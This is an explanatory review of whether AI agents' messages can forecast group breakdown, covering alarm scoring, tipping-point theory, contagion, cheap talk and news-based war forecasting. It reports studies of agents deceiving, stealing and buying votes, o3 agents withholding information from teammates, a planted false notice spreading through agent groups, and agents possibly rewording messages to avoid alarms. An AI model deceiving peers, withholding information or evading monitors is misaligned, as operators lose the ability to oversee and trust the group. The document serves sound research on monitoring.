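# Can AI agents' own messages warn of collective breakdown?

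## What is being forecast, and how a warning is scored

AI agents working in a group message one another, post on shared boards, keep notes in common files and vote on proposals, and the software that runs them usually stores all of it. Forecasting collective breakdown means using what the agents have written so far to estimate the chance that the group as a whole will fail within a stated period. Older, related work tries to predict wars, riots and quarrels among people from news reports, speeches and online talk.

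An operator might run ten agents that share a simulated town or a company's purchasing budget, with every message on file. Nothing has gone wrong yet, and the operator wants to know whether the group will fail next week. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town of this kind and lists among its open questions whether the first hours or days of a deployment are enough to forecast where it is heading. Before anyone can answer the operator's question, someone has to decide which event counts as failure, by when it must happen, and what to do about warnings that turn out to be wrong.

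### Agents, their messages and their actions

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an LLM agent as an LLM plus "scaffolding", software that gives it tools, memory and channels of communication so that it can carry out tasks on its own. The scaffolding turns some of the model's output into actions, such as making a payment, sending an email or deleting a file.

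An agent population is a set of agents that share an environment and can affect one another, whether or not anyone meant them to cooperate. The ten purchasing agents form a population, and so do the agents of rival firms on the same marketplace. Testing each agent alone is not enough to establish how the population will behave. Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that misreads a chart and passes the wrong figure to others, which build on it without checking.

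Such a population produces several kinds of record. Public text is whatever agents write where other agents or people can read it: messages, posts, votes, shared notes. A direct message to a single colleague counts, because somebody other than its author reads it. Private reasoning is the text a model produces for itself before it acts, addressed to nobody. Actions are the things that change the world outside the text, such as moving money or taking from a store. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, write the history of agent *i* up to time *t* as

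$$h_{i,t} = (o_{i,0},\, m_{i,0},\, a_{i,0},\, \ldots,\, o_{i,t})$$

where *o* stands for what the agent observes, *m* for the messages it receives and *a* for the actions it takes. In these terms, the operator is asking whether all the *m*'s up to Friday carry information about the *a*'s of the following week. Private reasoning has no symbol of its own here. It is a separate source of evidence, and a monitor that reads it is no test of what public text can do.

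### Four kinds of breakdown

A breakdown is a failure of the group, not just of one member. Four kinds matter here, and each must be marked by an event that an observer could date from the action records without reading any messages.

Norm collapse is the point at which most members stop following a rule the group had kept, so it cannot occur in a group that never kept the rule. If the ten agents have each drawn no more than a tenth of the weekly budget for a month, the collapse happens in the first week that the ledger shows six or more of them drawing above their share.

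Some researchers would object that this counts the wrong thing. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that social norms rest on shared expectations, which agents may lack even when they behave alike. It treats the emergence of a norm as a matter of several dimensions, with no yes-or-no threshold. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) also requires more than matching behaviour. It accepts the shared name that pairs of agents settle on in a naming game as a norm, partly because each agent has a stake in the others' choices and can influence them. The objection is right that a ledger cannot show whether a norm has ended or only a habit. But a forecast needs a dated event, and asking the agents what they expect of each other would make the definition of that event depend on text, which is also what is supposed to predict it.

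Open conflict begins when agents act to damage one another; threats do not count. In a town, this means assault, theft or arson. In an office, it might mean two agents deleting each other's files or revoking each other's access within the same week. Akkil and colleagues apply a strict version of this rule that counts punches, thefts and fires but excludes failed attempts.

Exhaustion of a shared resource is the easiest of the four to assign a time to. It occurs, for example, when a budget reaches zero before the quarter ends or a fish stock falls too low to regrow. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) measures how many rounds each simulated society survives before its stock crashes.

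Rule-breaking is spreading when the number of different agents breaking a rule grows from one period to the next. The total number of offences is a poor substitute for this measure because it can rise sharply when only one agent is offending. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, rebuilt the simulated town with a signed record of every action, and in one of their studies a single agent committed between 86 and 100 percent of all crimes. Rule-breaking can also spread without leading to norm collapse, for example by stalling at three offenders out of ten agents.

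Scoring relies on action records rather than a language model's reading of the logs because what agents say can differ from what they do. When Akkil and colleagues had a model search for deception in a town of mixed agents, it flagged 28 cases, of which the town's records confirmed 12. Some of the false alarms were truthful reports of real thefts. Agents also offered to buy votes far more often than they closed a deal. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, met a similar problem with customer-service agents, whose successes and failures can end in the same polite hand-off to a human. They judged success by the final state of the database, whereas a language model that read the transcripts called 99 percent of runs failures.

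Huang and colleagues use a simple definition of collusion based only on prices. In their experiment, three simulated sellers whose goods cost 10 to supply exchange messages and post prices for ten rounds. The experimenters record collusion if prices climb over the rounds or if the winning price stays at 15 or above. The label doesn't depend on whether the sellers wrote about cooperating, so their messages can be used as evidence.

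### Detecting, explaining and forecasting

Suppose the purchasing agents' spending norm collapses on a Thursday. Only a warning before Thursday forecasts the collapse. An alarm on Thursday afternoon detects it while it is under way, and a review the following month explains it by tracing it to one agent's misreading of an invoice. All three are useful, but evidence that a method does one of them well doesn't show that it does another well.

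*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes part of this distinction. It defines a decisive error as the earliest step in a failed run at which a correct move would still have allowed the group to succeed. A method that explains failures is given the complete run and told that it failed, and it identifies the step and the agent responsible. The paper's "online auditor" has a much harder task, because it sees only the steps so far and must decide after each one whether to continue or raise an alarm. It should still raise the alarm at the step where the error occurs, so it predicts the task's failure but detects the error.

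Other papers make their forecasts at different points. *Before Agents Speak* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk of failure before the agents exchange any messages, based on how well their roles match the task and who can talk to whom. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict whether a given error will appear in the next round of a debate. "Early" therefore has no fixed meaning in this literature, and a reader has to check what each paper measures it against.

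Hindsight makes it look easier than it is to turn an explanation of a breakdown into a forecast. Anyone who knows that a group broke down can reread its messages and find sharp words in the days before. The same sharp words may have appeared in many other weeks that ended without a breakdown, but nobody reread those messages.

Lead time is the interval between a warning and the event. Scoring normally also sets a window before the event in which a warning counts. In hospital forecasting, for example, *Temporal Label Smoothing for Early Event Prediction* (2022) credits a model with predicting an event if it raises an alarm at any time within a set number of hours beforehand. With a window alone, a warning six minutes ahead can count the same as one six days ahead, so the lead times need reporting too. Agents work fast enough that hours may be the wrong unit. In *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation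 in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead measured how much computation came after the warning. In failed runs that drew a warning, 58.1 percent of the tokens (the word fragments that models process) came after the first one. Stopping such a run automatically could therefore save much of its computation, but a person who must first read the log might have very little time to act.

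### Counting right and wrong warnings

The natural unit for the operator's question is the population-week, meaning one group watched for one week. The base rate is the share of those weeks that contain a breakdown, whether or not a warning was given. Recall is the share of breakdowns that a warning preceded. Precision is the share of warnings that a breakdown followed. The false-alarm rate is the share of weeks without a breakdown that draw a warning. People often confuse it with the share of warnings that are false, which can be a very different number.

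If 10 breakdowns occur in 1,000 population-weeks, the base rate is 1 percent. A monitor with a recall of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent would catch 8 of the 10 breakdowns. It would also give 99 false warnings in the 990 population-weeks without a breakdown. Of its 107 warnings, 8 would be correct, a precision of about 7 percent. The table compares this monitor with two improved versions.

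| | Original monitor | False-alarm rate cut to 1% | Recall raised to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns caught | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Breakdowns missed | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| False warnings | 99 | about 10 | 99 |
| Precision | about 7% | about 45% | about 9% |

Catching every breakdown barely helps precision. Cutting the false alarms to a tenth multiplies it by six. The general formula, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, is

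$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

and when *b* is small the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless *f* is smaller still.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for software that watches computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a million log entries a day and two intrusions that affect ten entries each, so 2 in every 100,000 entries come from an intrusion. Even a detector that never misses needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2 percent are real. Axelsson expected the person on duty to learn quickly to ignore the alarms. A monitor that scores every message instead of every week has a base rate closer to his than to 1 percent.

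The formula also shows why precision measured in a laboratory does not carry over to deployment. In preliminary runs for *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, most populations had collapsed by about round 50. At a base rate of one half, the original monitor would have a precision of 89 percent. An experimenter could report that number honestly, yet more than nine in ten of the same monitor's warnings could be false for an operator whose systems rarely collapse.

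Whether warnings that are right only 7 percent of the time are useful depends on what each one triggers. An operator who follows up all 107 warnings finds 8 of the 10 breakdowns by examining about a tenth of the weeks. That is worthwhile if each check takes ten minutes, but not if each warning shuts the agents down. The best alarm threshold therefore depends on how much work or disruption each warning causes.

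Recall is harder to score when a system can raise several alarms for the same event. *Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden* (2021) compares two classifiers that each get ten chances to flag every event. The first flags every event on five of its ten chances. The second flags half the events on all ten chances and never flags the rest. Their tallies of correct and incorrect predictions are almost identical, even though the second classifier misses half the events. Recall therefore has to count the breakdowns that were flagged in advance, rather than the flagged hours or messages.

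Recall is also hard to estimate from a small number of breakdowns. If a warning catches 8 out of 10, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 49 to 94 percent. The base rate is no easier to estimate. Hyland-Wood and colleagues found large differences between runs of their town under identical rules, so one run of one population is very little evidence of how often such populations fail.

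### Why a high AUROC can sit beside useless warnings

Most monitors produce a risk score, and somebody chooses the threshold above which the score becomes a warning. Researchers often summarise how well the score performs by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

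The original monitor in the table would look excellent by this measure. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width in quiet weeks and in breakdown weeks, a recall of 80 percent at a false-alarm rate of 10 percent gives an AUROC of about 0.93. The monitor whose warnings are right 45 percent of the time would score about 0.99. Precision rises from 7 percent to 45 percent between the two monitors, but AUROC, the measure papers usually report, rises by only 0.06.

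The problem arises because AUROC compares one breakdown week with one quiet week, whereas the operator has to pick out breakdown weeks from among 990 quiet ones. An AUROC of 0.93 means that a breakdown week scores higher than 93 percent of the quiet weeks on average, which leaves about 66 quiet weeks that look more alarming.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports this effect in real detectors, which look for agents under an attacker's control. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. With 2 percent of sessions under attack, it would raise 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions at a precision of 7.6 percent, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. In the eleven earlier evaluations that the paper audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the mixed test sets. The detector's precision also depended on the kind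 of harmless session, and was 11.7 percent when all of them were ordinary and 3.9 percent when all of them looked suspicious. In agent populations, the counterpart of a harmless session that looks suspicious is a week of loud argument after which no breakdown follows. A test set without such weeks will make any monitor that reads text look more precise than it is.

A score with a higher AUROC can still be the worse alarm. In *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015) compare two sample scores for predicting sudden deterioration in hospital patients, which has a base rate of about 2 percent per patient-day. The score with an AUROC of 0.93 has a precision of at most about 11 percent at a recall of 85 percent, so staff would examine about nine patients to find one in danger. The score with an AUROC of 0.88 reaches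 a precision of 30 percent at a recall of 70 percent, so they would examine about three.

Researchers disagree about the remedy. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016), written for political scientists, recommends that forecasters of rare events use the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) rejects this as a general rule and points out that AUROC keeps the same probabilistic meaning however rare the event is. That is true, but it also means an operator cannot use AUROC to work out how many warnings to expect. Both areas average over thresholds that nobody would choose. Romero-Brufau and colleagues ask for simpler figures that matter directly to the person on duty, namely recall at each usable threshold, together with precision or the number of alerts.

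### What a forecast has to beat

Even good figures need a baseline for comparison. A forecaster who calls all 1,000 weeks quiet is correct 99 percent of the time but catches no breakdowns. The original monitor, with 99 false warnings and 2 misses, is correct in about 90 percent of weeks, so accuracy alone ranks it below the forecaster who never warns.

A baseline forecast is a simple rule that a text-based forecast must beat, such as "next week will be like this week". Such rules can be surprisingly accurate. Naagarajan and Streif found that counting the steps in a run separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.716. For the related task of naming the step where a run went wrong, always picking the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time across their data. They therefore report each method's gain over the best rule that ignores content, a practice they take from skill scores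 in weather forecasting.

For agent populations, the comparison should be even stricter. The operator of the ten purchasing agents already has the ledger, and if it shows three agents overspending this week, that is a fair reason to worry about next week. The agents' messages belong in the forecast only if they help the operator detect breakdowns that would be missed using the ledger alone, or detect them sooner, with the same number of false alarms.

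## Theory: when a group's messages should and should not carry a warning

Messages can tell us more than the ledger only if an approaching breakdown changes the messages before it changes the spending. Ecology, epidemiology and economics each offer a theory of when that should happen. A group close to a tipping point may take longer to recover from each disturbance. A bad practice that agents pass on by message may show up in the messages as a growth curve. But agents that gain by misleading one another have little reason to write the truth, and their interests may clash most just before a conflict.

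### Slow recovery near a tipping point

Suppose one of the ten purchasing agents overspends on a Monday and complaints on the shared board jump. The count might return to normal by Wednesday in a healthy group but stay high for two weeks in a group close to breakdown. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviews the theory behind this slow recovery. It also cites an analysis of past climates that found signs of slow recovery before all eight of the abrupt changes examined.

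A tipping point is a threshold at which a small extra push sends a system abruptly into a different state. Near some tipping points, the forces that return the system to its usual state weaken, so it recovers more and more slowly from small shocks. Researchers call this critical slowing down. In Scheffer and colleagues' simplest example, the speed of recovery is proportional to the distance between the usual state and the point of no return, so it falls to zero when the two meet.

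An operator need not disturb the group on purpose to measure this, because small shocks arrive all the time. Let *x*(*t*) be the number of complaints on day *t*, counted from its usual level. Then

$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + \text{noise}$$

where *a* is the share of today's disturbance that remains tomorrow, and the noise is a fresh random shock with standard deviation *s*. The same *a* is the series' autocorrelation, the correlation between one day's value and the next. In the long run the variance *V* stays the same from day to day, so *V* = *a*²*V* + *s*², which gives

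$$V = \frac{s^2}{1-a^2}$$

With *a* = 0.5, a disturbance has almost disappeared after ten days, and the variance is 1.33*s*². With *a* = 0.95, 60 percent of it remains after ten days, and the variance is 10.3*s*², almost eight times as large even though the shocks are the same size.

A rise in both numbers over time is a possible warning. Nobody needs to interpret the messages to detect it, and the agents need not be honest or even aware that anything is wrong. But the same calculation works on the daily spending in the ledger, which may slow down just as early.

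### Where slowing down fails as a warning

The theory applies to a group that moves gradually towards its threshold. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) describes three other routes to sudden change, none of which is preceded by slowing down. One large shock can knock a system straight into another state. Ordinary random shocks can occasionally do the same to a stable system. Conditions can also change faster than the system can follow. If an operator halves the budget overnight, or installs a new model in all ten agents at once, slowing down in earlier complaints cannot warn of what follows. In some models, recovery even speeds up before the change, so variance and autocorrelation fall.

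False alarms are just as easy to get. If *a* stays at 0.5 but the shocks become 2.8 times as large, perhaps because the month is busy, the variance rises about as much as in the example above, even though no tipping point is near. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the signals and never tip. It helps to check autocorrelation as well as variance, because autocorrelation would not rise in the busy month. But Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes give 30 to 50 observations as a minimum for each estimate. Even with 50, an estimate of a true autocorrelation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.12, so a drift from 0.5 to 0.6 would be very hard to detect.

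The operator might also be tracking the wrong variable. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) describes fairly simple ecological models that collapse without showing the usual signals. A system with several variables recovers more slowly from disturbances along one particular combination of them, and a variable that hardly contributes to that combination looks normal until the collapse. Complaints could be such a variable, with the slowdown appearing only in the spending.

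Studies that look only at past collapses can make the warning signal seem stronger than it is. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They held conditions constant, so no tipping point was approaching, yet 266 runs collapsed by chance. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more before those collapses than they did across the runs as a whole. A population that reaches the threshold by chance has to get there through a quick string of losses, which looks like slow recovery. This pattern is no use for forecasting collapse, because a population that shows it will most likely recover.

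Boettiger and Hastings point out that replicated experiments avoid this problem. Researchers who study agent populations have an advantage over those who study climate history, because they can run the same simulated society a hundred times and keep the runs in which no breakdown occurred.

Even with fair sampling, the method can still give many false alarms. The same two researchers' *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) set the alarm to catch 90 percent of approaching transitions in simulated data. At that setting, rising variance gave a false alarm in 49 percent of cases where no transition was approaching, and a likelihood-based method did so in 55 percent. At either rate, if 1 percent of weeks end in breakdown, fewer than 2 in 100 warnings would be correct.

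Much of this theory was developed by studying lakes. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested it on long plankton records from nine of them. Of the 18 plankton communities (plant and animal plankton in each lake), only four had changed in the way the theory requires. Even with the data prepared to favour each method, most indicators did no better than chance. The best group of methods classified monthly series correctly 59 percent of the time and yearly series 71 percent, with uncertainty ranges that included 50 percent in both cases. In the monthly data, a machine-learning model recognised 92 percent of the transitions but only 20 percent of the series without one, so it flagged most series whether or not they contained a transition.

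Evidence from one human system, financial markets, is mixed. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* reports no slowing down before financial crashes. Market variability did rise before every known crash, but it also rose strongly seven times without a crash following. Given this evidence, an operator who sees complaints fade more slowly than they used to has a reason to look at the group more closely, but not enough to predict a breakdown.

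### Practices that spread by message

Contagion is a more direct reason to read the messages, because the problem spreads through them. For example, one purchasing agent writes that small orders do not count against the budget, and others read this, act on it and repeat it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models how a single false claim spreads through a group of agents. The same mathematics can describe the spread of a bad habit.

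Let β be the chance that one adopter's message wins over a given reader in one round, and δ the chance that an adopter drops the claim in that round. If all *n* agents read one another, the share of adopters *s* changes from round to round as follows:

$$s(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s(t) + \bigl(1-s(t)\bigr)\left[1-\bigl(1-\beta\, s(t)\bigr)^{n-1}\right]$$

The first term counts the adopters that keep the claim, and the second counts the new ones. The square bracket in the second term is the chance that at least one of the other agents wins over an agent that has not yet adopted. While adopters are few, each wins over about β(*n*−1) others per round and remains an adopter for 1/δ rounds on average, so it recruits about β(*n*−1)/δ others. The claim spreads if that number is above one and dies out if it is below one. The table applies the formula to ten agents with δ = 0.3, starting from a single adopter.

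| Chance β of winning over a reader | Recruits per adopter | Adopters after 5 rounds | Adopters in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.6 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 15% | 29% |
| 0.15 | 4.5 | 64% | 67% |

In the middle row, the practice spreads, and the messages show this, but it levels off at about three agents in ten, so a forecast of norm collapse would be wrong. In the bottom row, the majority quickly adopts the practice. The share goes from 10 to 18 to 31 percent in the first two rounds and passes half two rounds later, so an operator who waits for enough points to recognise a curve has little time left to act.

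The spread was even faster in experiments by Xie and colleagues. They tested groups of three or four agents built with six widely used software frameworks, and planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in one agent's instructions. With five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in groups where one agent was assigned to review the others' work. Where all the agents read a common conversation, this took at most three message steps. Larger groups may well give more warning, but these experiments cannot show that.

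How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In one framework, an error planted in the supervising agent reached the whole group, while the same error planted in a worker reached 9.7 percent of it. A monitor that counts mentions of the error without recording who wrote them and who read them would treat these two cases alike.

For groups in which not everyone reads everyone, Xie and colleagues replace *n*−1 with the spectral radius ρ(*A*), a number calculated from the table of who reads whom. Their condition for early growth is then

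$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

This condition is less useful as an alarm than it looks. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to groups of five agents, δ came out between 0 and 0.025, meaning that agents almost never dropped what they had picked up. With δ that low, nearly any group whose members answer one another is over the threshold, whether or not anything bad will happen. The condition can also miss real spread. In a one-way chain, where each agent reads only the one before it, no message comes back round, so ρ(*A*) is zero and the condition predicts no growth. Yet in the chain the researchers tested, the planted item reached 92 percent of the agents. Xie and colleagues call the indicator a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

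Adoption is also hard to measure from text. Xie and colleagues count an agent as adopting a claim only if its output relies on the claim, and they exclude outputs that reject it. A monitor that only counted mentions would show the same rising curve whether agents were relying on the claim or rejecting it.

### Talk between agents with different interests

Whether the agents mean what they write has hardly mattered so far, but it does in economists' theory of cheap talk, which covers messages that take no money or effort to send and that nobody can verify. The standard model comes from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

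Suppose a purchasing agent knows what share *m* of a spare fund its project needs, and any value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. It sends a message to the agent that controls the fund. The controller wants to pay out exactly *m*, but the requester wants a little more, *m* + *b*. If the controller believed exact figures, the requester would add *b* to each one. The controller can work this out, so it won't believe exact figures.

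Vaguer messages can still be credible. With *b* = 0.1, the most informative arrangement has two messages, "small" for needs below 0.3 and "large" for needs above it. The controller gives the average of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. A requester that needs exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, halfway between the two amounts, so it is indifferent between the messages. One that needs less prefers the smaller amount and one that needs more prefers the larger, so neither has a reason to lie. With *b* = 0.05, three messages are possible. Once *b* reaches 0.25, only one is possible, and the controller learns nothing from it.

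In this model, *b* measures how far the two agents' interests diverge. If diverging interests are leading to a conflict, the agents' messages become less informative as it approaches, which is the opposite of what an operator would want. Governments heading for war have the same incentive to reveal less, at least in public. Agents may also write differently once they learn that certain words set off an alarm.

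Messages may still carry a warning, because the model assumes that senders and readers reason perfectly about each other's motives, which language models may not do. An agent may announce a hostile plan when silence would serve it better. An operator who has both the messages and the ledger might also be able to see the decline in honesty. If an agent's stated needs used to match its invoices and no longer do, the mismatch is a warning that the operator could not get from either record alone.

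An operator also cannot assume that agents with the same instructions have the same interests in practice. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told groups of ten agents to maximise the group's total revenue. The agents needed information from one another to complete their tasks, and the sender lost nothing by sharing it. Groups running OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17 percent of what perfect cooperation would have.

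To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, the o3 groups reached 95 percent. When software made all the requests and the agents only had to answer them, the groups reached 15 percent. The o3 agents could do the work but were not passing on what they knew. Other models behaved quite differently; Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, reached 99 percent in the second test. This kind of withholding is hard to detect with a monitor that reads text, because the evidence is a missing message.

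Honest agents can also fail to warn because they do not know that a warning is due. *Saving Human Lives* (Helbing, Brockmann and colleagues, 2014) discusses crowd disasters, in which people have every reason to call for help. Their calls usually come too late, because people in a packed crowd cannot see far enough to notice the danger building. Crowd density is a better indicator, and dangerous surges become likely above roughly four to seven people per square metre. Agents that see only their own orders are in much the same position as people in the crowd. The counterpart of density is the money left in the budget, which is recorded in the ledger.

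### Messages that predict and messages that cause

Suppose a monitor finds that threats on the shared board usually come before overspending. The threats may cause the overspending, or a tight budget may cause both. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two properties that are easy to confuse here. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. Positive listening means that the messages change what another agent does. A survey, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), stresses that positive signalling does not guarantee positive listening, since a receiver can ignore even a very informative message.

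Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to play simple games in which each player could send a message before both chose an action. The payoffs changed every round, and both players could see them. The players' messages came to match their own next actions, so they appeared to be announcing their plans. The researchers then trained new pairs but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. The match between messages and actions was almost as strong, at 0.198 on their scale compared with 0.202 before. In about nine in ten of the simplest games, changing the message had almost no effect on the other player's choice.

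The match arose because one network produced both the message and the action. When the researchers gave each player separate networks for the two, the match fell to 0.028. They conjecture that such accidental matches can occur wherever messages and actions share part of a network. An LLM agent also produces both with one model, so its messages might reveal its next action even when other agents ignore them. That inference extrapolates from very small networks, but if it holds, such messages would be useful for forecasting.

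However, such a signal may disappear when the operator changes the model or the software around it. It may also be redundant. In this experiment, a program that predicted a player's action from the payoffs did almost as well without the message as with it. And if the messages influence nobody, deleting the threats from the board will not prevent the overspending.

Only an intervention can show whether messages influence other agents. Someone has to change or remove a message, keep everything else the same and see whether the other agents act differently. For the purchasing agents, that could mean restarting the group many times from the same saved point, leaving the threat in half of the runs and removing it from the others.

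The same test applies to contagion. Xie and colleagues fitted their model by tracking a random codeword, which other agents could hardly have produced without reading it. But ten agents running on the same model might each find a loophole in the budget rules on their own within a few days, and the log would then show a growth curve without any contagion.

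## Retrospective studies: forecasting war and political violence from news text

Researchers who forecast wars test their methods on the past, because they cannot rerun a war the way an operator can restart a group of agents with one message removed. They give a model the news up to some date, have it forecast the next month or year, and compare the forecast with what happened.

### Counting words of tension

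Chadefaux (2014), in *Early warning signals for war in the news*, built a weekly index of tension for 167 countries from January 1902 to December 2011. According to Helbing and colleagues, a program searched the Google News Archive, a collection of over 60 million newspaper pages, for each country's name together with words such as "crisis", "clash", "antagonism" or "attack". Each match raised that country's score for the week.

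Scores were clearly higher before interstate wars (wars between states with at least 1,000 battle deaths) and typically began to rise well in advance. The index also gave earlier warnings than existing models after Chadefaux controlled for type of government, relative power and military spending. Researchers usually measure such variables once a year, so they do little to identify a dangerous month.

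Using only information available at the time, Chadefaux could predict the start of a war within the next few months with "up to 85% confidence". The index improved forecasts more than a year before interstate wars and six months before civil wars. The 85 percent is a best case and doesn't show how many wars the forecasts missed. Chadefaux gives more useful figures in a conference abstract on the same work, which reports that the method forecast over 70 percent of large wars and raised false alarms in 16 percent of observations. If war followed 1 percent of the observations, only about 4 percent of the warnings would be right.

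Helbing and colleagues also report that war was more likely when the weekly count had varied a lot over the past year, and they connect this to the theory of tipping points. This variation may partly duplicate the signal from the count itself, since counts usually vary more when their average is higher.

### From articles to topics

A keyword index depends on someone choosing the right words in advance, and it ignores the rest of each article. Mueller and Rauh (2018), in *Reading Between the Lines*, instead used the full text of more than 700,000 articles on 185 countries, published between 1975 and 2015 in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Economist*. Software removed common words such as "to" and reduced the others to their stems, so that "running" and "ran" both became "run". Even after the researchers dropped the rarest terms, about 900,000 distinct words and short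 phrases remained, far too many for a regression on a few thousand country-years.

To shrink this number, they used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which treats each article as a mixture of a few topics, and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. The researchers choose the number of topics, in this case 15, but don't name the topics or supply any word lists.

A made-up example with two topics and three words shows how it works. The table gives the probability of each word within each topic.

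| Word | Topic A | Topic B |
|---|---|---|
| troops | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| attack | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| judge | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Suppose an article looks like 20 percent topic A and 80 percent topic B, and the program has to calculate which topic more likely produced the word "attack". It multiplies each topic's share of the article by the word's probability in that topic, which is 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B. The products are 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for A and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for B, so the two are equally likely. In an article that is 80 percent topic A, the products are 0.32 and 0.02, so there is a 94 percent probability that the word came from A. "Attack" therefore counts as stronger evidence of fighting in a war report than in a court report, whereas a keyword count would treat the two alike.

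The program starts without the table or the mixtures, so it first assigns every word to a topic at random. It then goes through the text many times, reassigning each word by this rule and updating the table and the mixtures as it goes. Words that often occur in the same articles gradually end up in the same topic. A person can then look at the most likely words and call topic A "conflict" and topic B "justice", but the forecast works without the names.

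Mueller and Rauh then calculated each topic's share of all the text about a country in a year. If one article has 1,000 words and is 80 percent topic B, and another has 3,000 words and is 20 percent topic B, then topic B's share is (800 + 600) / 4,000, or 35 percent. They used shares because coverage ranges from one article to more than 5,500 per country per year.

Finally, a regression turns the shares into a risk of conflict in the following year:

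$$\text{risk}_{i}(t+1) = a + c_i + \sum_k b_k\,\theta_{i,k}(t)$$

Here θ is the share of topic *k* in the news about country *i*, *b* is a weight that the regression estimates from past conflicts, and *c* is a constant for each country. Mueller and Rauh repeated the procedure for every year from 1995 to 2013, each time using only earlier text, so the vocabulary could change with events. The most likely words of one conflict topic included "serb" and "gulf" in 1995, and "taliban" and "insurg" (the stem of "insurgent") in 2015.

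### Dangerous countries and dangerous years

A country with many past wars gets a high constant *c*, so a model can score well by predicting war in the same countries every year. To separate this effect from the ability to predict timing, Mueller and Rauh calculated each forecast with and without the country constants, and did the same for models based on earlier research. The table shows the AUROC for forecasts of the outbreak of civil war in the following year.

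| Basis of the forecast | With country constants | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Rainfall | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Economic and political variables | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Event data with economic and political variables | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Conflict keywords with conflict history and institutions | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Country constants alone | 0.81 | 0.46 |

The bottom row shows a model whose only input is where conflict broke out before. It scores 0.81, better than several of the models with real predictors, but it cannot detect when a country is becoming more dangerous. Similarly, if a company runs fifty groups of agents and the same three always quarrel, a monitor could get a high AUROC by flagging those three, without ever detecting a change in any group.

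The model in the keyword row combines word counts with slow-moving variables, so the row is not a fair test of Chadefaux's index. When Mueller and Rauh used the counts alone, the counts helped predict timing, although adding topics improved the predictions further.

Slow-moving variables can even improve just before violence breaks out. Democracies have fewer civil wars than other countries, but within a country the standard democracy score tends to be higher just before a war. A well-known index of state fragility was falling in Syria, Libya and Egypt right before the violence of 2011.

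Dropping the constants lowers the topic model's overall score a little but improves its predictions of new conflicts. For countries with no earlier civil war in the data, the AUROC was 0.83 without the constants and 0.76 with them. With data up to 2010, the model with constants predicted civil war in Chad, Sri Lanka, Uganda, Colombia and the Philippines, all of which had seen several recent outbreaks. The model without constants ranked Libya and Syria much higher. Its precision was still only about 10 percent.

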